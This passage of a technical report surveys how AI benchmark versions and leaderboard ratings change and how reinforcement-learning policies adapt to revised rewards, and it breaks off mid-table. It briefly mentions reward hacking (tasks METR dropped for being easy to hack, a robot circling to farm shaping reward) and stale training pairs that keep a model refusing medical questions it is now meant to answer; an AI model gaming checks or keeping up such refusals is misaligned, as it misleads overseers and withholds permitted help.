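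METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 228. It had found some tasks confusing or easy to reward-hack, and others had scoring errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

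METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a score on the old version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. The oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
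| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old version and about 59 times on the new one, a gap of nearly six doublings instead of four. A single conversion factor can't make the two versions' scores comparable, because the estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones.

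METR tried to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with the old software, Vivaria, and 78 with the new software, Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The new tasks raised the estimate with either software, while the new software lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. Few testers run this kind of check, and without it nobody could tell whether scores changed because the tasks were better or because the models used their tools differently.

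The revision also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the leading horizon fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grow about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The two trends rest on slightly different sets of models. METR notes that the new figure lies within the old one's margin of error, but considers this weak reassurance. The margin describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were in the old set. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

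The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at about 196 days. But METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old ones with the new estimates for later models. This treats old and new minutes as the same unit, although the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell by a third or more on retesting. If the estimates for the three earliest models would have fallen by a similar share, growth since 2019 has been faster than the combined trend suggests.

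The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* used the new version of METR's time horizon estimates to argue that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and that this suggested artificial general intelligence would arrive soon. The old version already showed this acceleration, with a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. On the new version, the doubling time was 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year.

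On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It models the chance that a model succeeds at a task as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with one important difference: METR sets a task's difficulty by how long people take, not by how models do on it. Adding a new model therefore can't change an old model's horizon, though adding new tasks can.

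The mistake was an extra term that penalised steep curves. A curve that is too shallow tends to cross the 50% line too late for a strong model and too early for a weak one. METR found that removing the term shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Because METR had kept the results and only the calculation had changed, it could apply the correction to every model without running any of them again.

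METR's note on the correction describes other reasonable choices that would have changed the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it sometimes failed very short tasks, which made the curve shallow. When METR's analyst changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and the analyst thought the model's high scores on a few public research tasks were probably genuine.

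These choices matter most for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR still offers both versions on the same page, so anyone can check whether a claim about progress holds on each.

### A year of the Intelligence Index

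Artificial Analysis changes its index, a weighted average of about ten tests, much more often than METR does. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three tests that AI companies had often cited in their marketing. The top score fell from 73 to about 50. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, seven of the ten tests had been in the previous version, so replacing three was enough to make the old and new totals incomparable.

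Artificial Analysis's version history lists the changes that followed. The table omits two smaller updates in September, which changed the AI judges for some tests and how Artificial Analysis calculates ratings from their verdicts.

| Version | Month in 2026 | Main changes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | Upgraded tests of office work, command-line tasks and customer service; dropped a saturated test of following instructions | Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61 to 56 |
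| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three tests; corrected customer service grading | Most models moved by less than a point |
| 4.2 | September | Added long office projects and questions about long documents; dropped GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points |
| 4.3 | September | Replaced the command-line and customer service tests | Claude Opus 5 had 51, down from 63 in August |
| 5.0 | October | Added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three | GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57; GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32 |
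| 5.0.1 | November | Corrected physics grading | All models regraded on the physics test |

Whether Artificial Analysis rescored old models depended on the size of the change. It moved every published score to version 4.1.1, and for 5.0.1 it regraded every model on the corrected physics test. Adding a new test is more expensive because every model has to take it. Six days after version 5.0 came out, *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) found published version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in an online gallery of model designs, though more may have followed. The gallery marked the other models' scores as missing and kept the older version's totals under a separate label so that readers could still rank models by them.

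Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back updates during several major model launches to keep the index stable, but that progress had become too fast to wait for version 5. It then released two new versions in one month. Its reason was sensible, because readers would have learned little about the newest models from a stable index of saturated tests. With version 5.0, Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. The main index can therefore change as often as Artificial Analysis likes, provided that readers who want to measure progress know to use the Progress Index instead.

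One part of the index is frozen on purpose. For AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, AI judges compare two models' work and software turns the results into *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on wins, losses and the opponents' ratings. A model's rating can therefore change when others join, even if its own work stays the same. To prevent this from changing old totals, Artificial Analysis fixes the rating it uses in the index on the day it adds a model. It converts the rating $E$ to a score between 0 and 1 with

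$$\frac{E-500}{2000}$$

and gives the result a weight of 15%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 is worth 9.8 points on the index. If new arrivals later pushed it down by 100, the model would lose 0.75 points without having done anything differently.

Freezing avoids that loss, but two models added months apart then have ratings from different pools of opponents. Artificial Analysis limits the problem by fixing the rating of one model, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, at 1000. This keeps the whole scale from sliding up or down, but other models' ratings can still move relative to the fixed one.

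### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these breaks by treating each benchmark as a question in item response theory. It combines 41 benchmarks and links any two of them through the models tested on both. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI's researchers wrote with members of Google DeepMind's safety team. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that Google DeepMind funded the paper but that Epoch has full rights over the index.

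Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and slope of benchmark $b$. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores alone, without using release dates or the amount of computing power behind a model. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

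In an invented example, a model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The hard benchmark must then be about 14 points more difficult. A later model scores nearly 100% on the easy benchmark, which shows little except that it is far ahead. It scores 50% on the hard one, so its capability is about 14 points above the first model's. If the easy benchmark disappears, the later model keeps its place on the scale, and its scores can link the next benchmark to that scale.

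The slopes matter because benchmarks differ in how wide a range of models they can distinguish. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. But going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A simple average of the two scores would make models appear to improve suddenly as their capability passed 145.4 and then stall.

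Every new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the estimated capability of every model tested on that benchmark. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own results haven't changed. Epoch may also change which models it uses to fix the scale. So a developer quoting a score needs to give the date, just as one quoting the Intelligence Index needs to give the version.

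The method assumes that one number can describe a model well enough to predict its scores on every benchmark. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Developers can also raise a model's position by preparing for particular benchmarks. Epoch has some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail the leaders.

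Joining benchmarks also requires enough models in common. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment, because it is hard to tell from a score near either end of the range how far a model is above or below a benchmark. Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and added many internal tests. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, so few results connect the internal tests to the public ones that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable to Epoch's, even though both use the same formula.

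### Ratings when the pool changes

Head-to-head ratings have no fixed questions at all, so everything depends on who plays whom. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like that of chess, where the expected share of wins for A against B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

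A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model's rating stays fixed after its last votes, but the users, their questions and the other models keep changing. Suppose that model X beats Y 64% of the time when most users ask about trivia, and then X retires. A year later most users want help with programming, and Y beats Z 64% of the time. The ratings now put X 200 points above Z, which implies that X would win 76% of their contests. But nobody has compared the two, and X may be bad at programming. If Y had also retired before Z arrived, no votes would connect X to Z, and the gap between their ratings would have no basis.

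The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and flawed simulations, but they thanked its authors for the feedback and said they planned improvements. Their published policy already allowed them to retire a model once it had 3,000 votes and there were two newer models in the same series. This is a reasonable way to save votes for models that people still use, but readers can't learn from the policy which models have been retired, and they need to know that to judge how far to trust an old rating.

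In chess, a changing pool distorted the ratings so much that the sport's governing body, FIDE, rewrote them. Many new players, often children who were improving quickly, had ratings below their real strength. They took points from established players, and lower-rated players in general did better against higher-rated ones than the formula predicted. On 1 March 2024 FIDE made a one-time adjustment to every standard rating below 2000:

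$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+0.4\,(2000-R_{\text{old}}).$$

A player rated 1600 moved up to 1760, and one rated 1900 moved up to 1940. The gap between them shrank from 300 points to 180, so the stronger player's expected score against the weaker one fell from 85% to 74%.

Players had already earned their ratings, and FIDE rescaled them without taking points from anyone. It also kept the players in the same order and published the formula, so anyone can work out an old rating from a new one. Some players were still worse off. Someone who had worked for years to reach 1950 gained 20 points, while a player on 1400 gained 240, which greatly narrowed the gap between them. A player on 1700 moved up to 1820 and could no longer enter a tournament for those below 1800 unless the organisers raised the limit. FIDE had a good reason to accept these losses, because predictions based on the old rating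 gaps were wrong, but the losses show that a conversion can affect people even when it preserves everyone's rank.

### Scores that no conversion can recover

Once a provider withdraws a model, testers can regrade its saved answers but can't run it on new tasks. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, while METR was still using the old software. Other testers could do the same whenever a provider announces a retirement, ideally with a stock of private questions that they intend to use later. For models already withdrawn, a linked score is an estimate based on how other models' scores changed, and leaderboards should label it as an estimate.

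A conversion also can't preserve the meaning of a score when the new test measures something else. Even if enough agents took both FrontierCode and the test it replaced in the Coding Agent Index for the linear formula to convert any old score into a new one, the converted score would only predict how maintainers would judge the agent's work, because they wouldn't have seen any of it. The prediction would be least reliable for an agent like Team A's, whose strengths the new test doesn't measure, and the developer of such an agent would have the most reason to dispute it.

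## What a trained policy does when its reward changes

Changing a reward function doesn't change a trained policy until training resumes. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with three simulated agents that had learned to cover three landmarks. They froze the agents' network and rewrote the reward ten times to suit instructions about speed, safety or coordination. The agents succeeded in 85% of episodes every time.

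Four things can slow a policy's adaptation once training resumes. Its value estimates may still predict the old reward, its stored experience may be labelled with old rewards, it may no longer try the actions that the new reward favours, and a penalty may keep it close to an earlier model. The evidence on the first three comes from small tasks, such as driving a cart up a hill or moving a simulated arm. The penalty mainly concerns language models.

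### Value estimates that still predict the old reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test around a reward that changes in only one place. (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation.) An agent moves around a space with an exit at each end. Reaching exit T1 pays 4, reaching T2 pays 2, and nothing else pays anything. Once the agent has learned this, the experimenters cut T1's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small zone around T1, which it can leave only through T1 itself. The question is whether it will now head for T2 when it starts from somewhere else.

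Suppose a state outside the zone is 3 steps from T1 and 5 from T2, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. The first step's reward counts in full, so a reward on the third step is multiplied by $0.9^2$ and one on the fifth by $0.9^4$.

| | Value of going to T1 | Value of going to T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 2 × 0.656 = 1.31 |
| After the cut | 1 × 0.81 = 0.81 | 2 × 0.656 = 1.31 |

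Going to T1 has become a stranded strategy, although nothing near this state has changed. Any T1 reward below 1.62 would have had the same effect.

An agent that learns values only from its own steps can't discover this while it stays inside the zone. Its estimates for states near T1 fall, but its estimate for the outside state stays at 3.24 because the agent never goes there. An agent with a *world model*, which predicts where each action leads and the reward it gives, can in principle combine the new T1 reward with what it learned earlier and recalculate the value of every state.

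In the last stage of the test, van Seijen and colleagues let each agent train on the whole space again. They measured its *regret*, which is roughly the number of training steps it spent still failing to reach T2. They also ran each method without any earlier training, which shows whether work done for the old reward had helped. These are the results on a small grid:

| Method | Regret without earlier training | Regret with earlier training |
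|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (no world model) | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa (no world model) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| World model, all values recalculated at every step | 7,290 | 0 |
| World model predicting one step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| World model predicting five steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The last two methods differ only in how far ahead they predict. A prediction of where the agent will be five steps after an action depends on what the agent does in the other four steps, and the model had learned that from an agent heading to T1. Its earlier training didn't help at all, although the same kind of training gave the agent that recalculated everything a complete head start. How much earlier training helped therefore depended heavily on the form in which the agent had stored what it learned.

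Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Their version checks only whether an agent learns to choose well everywhere while its training is still confined to the zone. Three agents with world models did about equally well under the old reward, but only the one that recalculated the values of randomly chosen states adapted to the new reward. Of the other two, one recalculated only the value of its current state, and the other had a model that looked two steps ahead.

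Adapting partially to a changed reward can be worse than not adapting at all. Sarsa, which hadn't adapted, still walked to T1 and collected 1, while the two methods that had partially adapted mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

MuZero, a planning system with record results on Atari games, also updates values mainly for the states it visits. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains why it has trouble with the test. Van Seijen and colleagues compared MuZero with Sarsa on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. MuZero had a regret of 2,240 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, so it adapted faster but still far from immediately.

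### Stored experience with the old rewards

Many agents store past steps and the reward each one earned in a *replay buffer*, then train on random samples from it. When the reward function changes, the buffer still contains the old rewards.

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn a world model from images, on a simulated arm with two targets in place of the exits. Neither adapted. With its old buffer, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the experimenters emptied the buffer as the reward changed, it learned the new T1 reward but lost its estimates for everywhere else, a failure called *catastrophic forgetting*, because it now trained only on the zone around T1. A large buffer therefore preserves wrong labels, but shrinking or emptying it also discards correct knowledge.

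Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, repeated the experiment and found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer estimated T1's reward at about 2.5. This is halfway between 4 and 1, as expected if half of its T1 examples were old. In the worked example, a T1 reward of 2.5 would be worth 2.03 from the outside state, so the agent would still go the wrong way. It would switch to T2 only once old examples made up less than about 21% of those at T1.

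Their remedy was to make the buffer forget locally. A full buffer ordinarily drops its oldest step, wherever that step happened, but theirs drops the oldest step near the new one. New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience there and leaves the record of T2 alone. Nearness is measured with a second network, which learns early in training to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other.

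With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler method called deep Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible return after the change. On Mountain Car, Dyna-Q needed only about 30,000 stored steps, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. On a small grid world, the largest ordinary buffers did well while new T1 examples outnumbered the old ones and some record of T2 remained, then did worse as that record disappeared.

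The fix has only been shown to work under fairly easy conditions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed rewards but not the effects of actions, and used tasks that an agent can explore by moving at random. Reaching a target on the arm task took about 25 actions, and they warn that longer tasks might also require better planning.

### A policy too confident to explore

A simple calculation shows how slowly a policy returns to an action that it rarely tries. Many policies turn a list of preferences $\theta$ into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$. On average, a training step changes the preference for action $a$ in proportion to

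$$\pi(a)\,(r(a)-\bar r),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward.

Suppose the agent makes a single choice between T1, which now gives a reward of 1, and T2, which gives 2. If it chose each with probability 0.5, its preference for T2 would rise on average by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the learning rate. If earlier training has left T2 with a probability of one in ten thousand, the average rise is about 0.0001 times the learning rate. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, call such a policy saturated. In a simulation of a one-decision problem in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy with a bad starting point spent about 8 million updates near the wrong answer.

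The agent still expects 4 from T1 but now gets 1. The usual rule multiplies this shortfall by the probability that the agent would have done something else, so the preference for T1 falls by only 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003. Garg and colleagues proposed a rule that leaves out this factor, so the preference falls by the full 3. An outdated value estimate is then useful because it pushes the policy back towards trying other actions until the estimate becomes accurate. In their tests on simple choice problems and some longer tasks, the new rule handled saturation much better.

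A more common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This can work, but the bonus changes the objective, so the resulting policy may differ from the one that is best under the reward alone.

### A penalty for leaving the old policy

Developers of language models often restrain the policy on purpose. As *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes, reinforcement learning for these models usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model:

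$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The reference is usually the model at the start of this training stage, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025).

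The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives some answer a probability of one in ten thousand, and the new reward favours it by 1 point over every other answer. The best policy gives that answer 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. More training won't raise the 1.5%, because it is already optimal. To raise it, the developer has to weaken the penalty, strengthen the reward or choose another reference model.

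The choice of reference matters more when a developer revises the reward repeatedly. If each round of training starts from the last model and uses it as the reference, the penalty preserves habits learned under the previous reward. Developers sometimes want this. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, describes adding a term that keeps a model close to its earlier approved versions, so that it retains good behaviour when regulations or norms change. But such a term also preserves habits that made sense only under the old reward.

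Factors other than the penalty can also keep a language model from changing. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, set these stances, and later training on people's preferences between answers barely changed them. This was true of three preference-training methods, including SimPO, which uses no reference model, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. The two preference datasets may have done little to push the stances in a new direction. Neither was designed to reverse what the models had learned before, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a reward designed to do that.

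### Revisions that leave the best policy unchanged

Some revisions to a reward strand no optimal strategy at all. Suppose a designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might measure how close it is to a goal. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Each state's potential enters once as a bonus on arrival and once as a charge on departure, so over an episode of $T$ steps nearly everything cancels:

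$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't affect. In the LoCA example, giving the outside state a potential of 0.5 lowers the value of going to T1 from 0.81 to 0.31 and the value of going to T2 from 1.31 to 0.81, so T2 is still ahead by 0.5.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward guarantees this. They traced some well-known failures to such rewards. For instance, if a designer rewards a robot for every step towards a goal but doesn't penalize steps away from it, the robot may collect more reward by moving in circles than by reaching the goal.

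Shaping a reward in this way is meant to speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting with value estimates that already include the potential, so it works like a good first guess that experience can later correct.

The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. But even if the best policy stays the same, a learner can be thrown off course. It judges an action partly by its estimate for the next state $s'$, and after a change that estimate still reflects the old potential. The action then looks better than it should by

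$$\gamma\left[\Phi_{\mathrm{new}}(s')-\Phi_{\mathrm{old}}(s')\right].$$

If the next state's potential has risen by 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent overvalues the action by 0.9 until its estimate catches up. Actions that lead to other states have different errors, so the agent may choose the wrong action. If the potential keeps changing, the estimates may never catch up.

Keddouri and colleagues tested this with teams of three agents. A small language model turned an operator's instructions into five weights, which determined the potential. The agents learned from a buffer of 5,000 past episodes. In one condition, the language model issued new weights before every episode. In another, the weights moved only a fifth of the way towards the model's latest values each time, and in a third they stayed fixed for long phases of training.

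| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Smoothed weights | Weights fixed within phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| Collecting food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% | over 94% |
| Small combat game | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Constant revision ruined performance on the first task, although the added rewards were only about 5% as large as the ordinary ones. In the food task, even an unstable signal helped greatly, because agents without shaping almost never found anything to learn from. The harm also depended on the learning method. With a simpler way of combining the agents' values, success at covering landmarks fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%.

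Keddouri and colleagues partly blame bonuses and penalties that no longer cancel within an episode. But the weights changed only between episodes, so the bonuses and penalties within any single episode should still have cancelled. Outdated reward labels in the replay buffer and value estimates that lagged behind the new weights seem more likely causes. A learner that stored the five underlying measurements with each step could recalculate its old labels whenever the weights changed. Comparing it with an ordinary learner would help separate the effect of outdated labels from that of lagging value estimates.

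Smoothing isn't dependable yet. In single trial runs on the landmark task, success ended at 86% when moving a fifth of the way each time, but at 42% when moving a tenth.

A single late change did even more damage. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team that covered the landmarks 80% of the time, fixed the weights to suit a new instruction and trained for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% for each of the three instructions they tried. The new potential didn't change during this training, so by the theorem the best policy was the same as before, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will stay near it. None of the three runs kept the old weights, so restarting the training may also have contributed.

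### Flipped rewards and deliberate forgetting

*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on two tasks whose rewards reverse. In ChooseBox, an agent earns up to 10 points for picking up the right one of two boxes and loses up to 10 for picking up the wrong one. The boxes swap roles three times in 2 million steps without changing appearance. In the other task, a spacecraft has to land on one of two pads, and the target pad switches about eight times in a million steps.

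Their remedy gradually erases values that the agent has stopped checking. During training, the algorithm picks states at random and pulls their value estimates towards a neutral baseline $b$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,b.$$

With $\eta = 0.015$ and a baseline of 0, an estimate of 3.24 that the agent never refreshes falls to about 0.71 after 100 pulls. New rewards keep correcting the estimates for states the agent still visits.

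The table gives average returns over the whole of training, from ten runs of each method.

| Method | ChooseBox | Lander, on/off engines | Lander, adjustable engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner with a replay buffer | 0.7 | −280.6 | −25.7 |
| The same learner with value decay | 1.6 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Periodic resets of the network | 0.4 | 1.8 | −4.1 |
| Penalty for leaving the network's initial parameters | −0.1 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
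| PPO, which trains only on fresh experience | 0.1 | 24.1 | −0.2 |
| Learner that stops training early | −0.6 | −110.9 | −37.0 |

On the first version of the lander, the ordinary learner did much worse than one that stopped learning a fifth of the way through and so ignored the reward changes, because the ordinary learner kept training on a mixture of old and new rewards. PPO, which does not train on old experience, did best on this lander but failed to learn ChooseBox.

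Value decay had the best average rank across these tasks and three others in which the physics changed, though its lead was not statistically significant. It also helped when Störck and colleagues kept the tasks constant, except on ChooseBox, where it made no difference. Some of the improvement on the lander may therefore be unrelated to the flips. The improvement on ChooseBox is better evidence of adaptation, but a score of 1.6 is still poor when a quick correct choice earns nearly 10.

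The method also discards information that is still correct. An agent confined to the zone around T1 would gradually lose its estimate of T2's value, because it could never go back to check. Local forgetting avoids this problem but requires a way to identify which memories the new experience replaces.

### Keeping knowledge of the world apart from the reward

An agent would have less to relearn if it stored what its actions lead to separately from what those outcomes are worth. *Successor features* are one way to do this. The designer, or a network, describes each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$. For each policy $\pi$, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to encounter:

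$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_0)+\gamma\,\phi(s_1)+\gamma^{2}\phi(s_2)+\dots\right].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=z^{\top}\phi(s)$, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of its successor features, $z^{\top}\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$.

The LoCA example needs only two features, one for arriving at T1 and one for arriving at T2. From the outside state, the policy of going to T1 has successor features of 0.81 and 0, and the policy of going to T2 has 0 and 0.656. With reward weights of 4 and 2, the policies have values of 3.24 and 1.31. When T1's reward falls, the agent changes the weight of 4 to 1, and the values become 0.81 and 1.31. The agent can then switch to T2 immediately, without relearning either route.

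Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, applied this to networks that learn a family of policies in advance, one for each set of weights. Given a new reward, such a network only has to work out the weights. Their method estimates the weights from the rewards it receives and tries the most promising policy that fits the evidence so far. On simulated walking and running bodies, it took about five episodes to match a policy chosen using 50,000 labelled examples.

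In another test, a simulated walker had to match a target speed that began to rise or fall after the first 10,000 steps of a 30,000-step run. The walker struggled to follow the target when the method counted all past rewards equally. Counting older rewards less solved this, but when their influence declined too fast, the method had too little evidence and could settle on poor behaviour. Old reward labels therefore cause trouble here too, although they distort only a short list of weights and leave the agent's knowledge of how to walk intact.

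This approach works well for revisions that change how much known features matter. If the new aim depends on something the features don't record, no choice of weights can express it, and the network needs further training.

### What may carry over to language models

A language model picks each token with the softmax formula, so the arithmetic of rare actions applies to it too. Developers can get around the problem by writing examples of the rare answer and training the model to imitate them first. This option isn't available for every control task.

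Old labels in a replay buffer are probably a smaller problem. As Keddouri and colleagues note, training from human feedback typically uses fresh output from the current model. But the scores for that output often come from a second model, trained on earlier comparisons to predict people's judgements. Some methods also train directly on stored pairs of better and worse answers. If a company decides that its model should answer medical questions it used to refuse, training on pairs that favour refusal will keep reinforcing refusal until somebody removes or relabels them. Applying local forgetting here would mean replacing only the affected pairs. That would require a good test of which pairs the new policy affects, and closeness between medical questions is harder to define than closeness between positions on a grid.

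As in the LoCA test, a company might retrain a language model on a few hundred examples of a new rule and hope that its behaviour also changes in related situations the examples don't cover. LoCA results can't predict how far the change would spread, because language models often generalise from examples much better than an agent on a grid. But the results are a reason to test the model on situations outside the retraining set.

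A language model can also adapt without further training, by using instructions and past results in its input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that work this way. After a reward switches, text from before the switch can mislead the agent, though it may become useful again if the old reward returns. Deleting outdated text takes far less computation than retraining a network, but the agent or its developer still has to recognise which parts are out of date.

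## Primacy bias and the loss of ability to learn

Earlier training can leave a network's parameters in a state where it learns very little, even from accurate new examples. Removing outdated text or reward labels corrects the data an agent learns from, but it doesn't restore the network's ability to learn.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) introduced the term *primacy bias* to deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). There it means a network's tendency to overfit its earliest experience, which harms later learning. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to form a view from the first facts they learn and pay less attention to later ones.

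### Overfitting the first hundred steps

Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a replay buffer and normally updates its networks once per step. In one version of the experiment, they paused after the first 100 steps, updated the networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

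Nobody would train a robot this way in practice, so a milder experiment used nine updates per step throughout. That agent did poorly too. But an untrained network given its replay buffer learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data contained enough to learn the task, but the old network could no longer use it. This problem differs from an agent rarely trying the right action. On a pole-balancing task, another agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts and still learned nothing from them.

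Their remedy was to replace some or all of the network's parameters with new random ones at regular intervals, while keeping the replay buffer. Resets raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) from 501 to 656 for SAC, and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, a method that learns from images. The margins of error overlap for SAC but not for DrQ. Performance dropped suddenly at each reset, but the agent could regain its previous level within a few thousand steps because it still had its old data. When they emptied the buffer as well, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch.

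The 501 and 656 come from the best settings without and with resets, and those settings differ. This table changes only the number of updates per step:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
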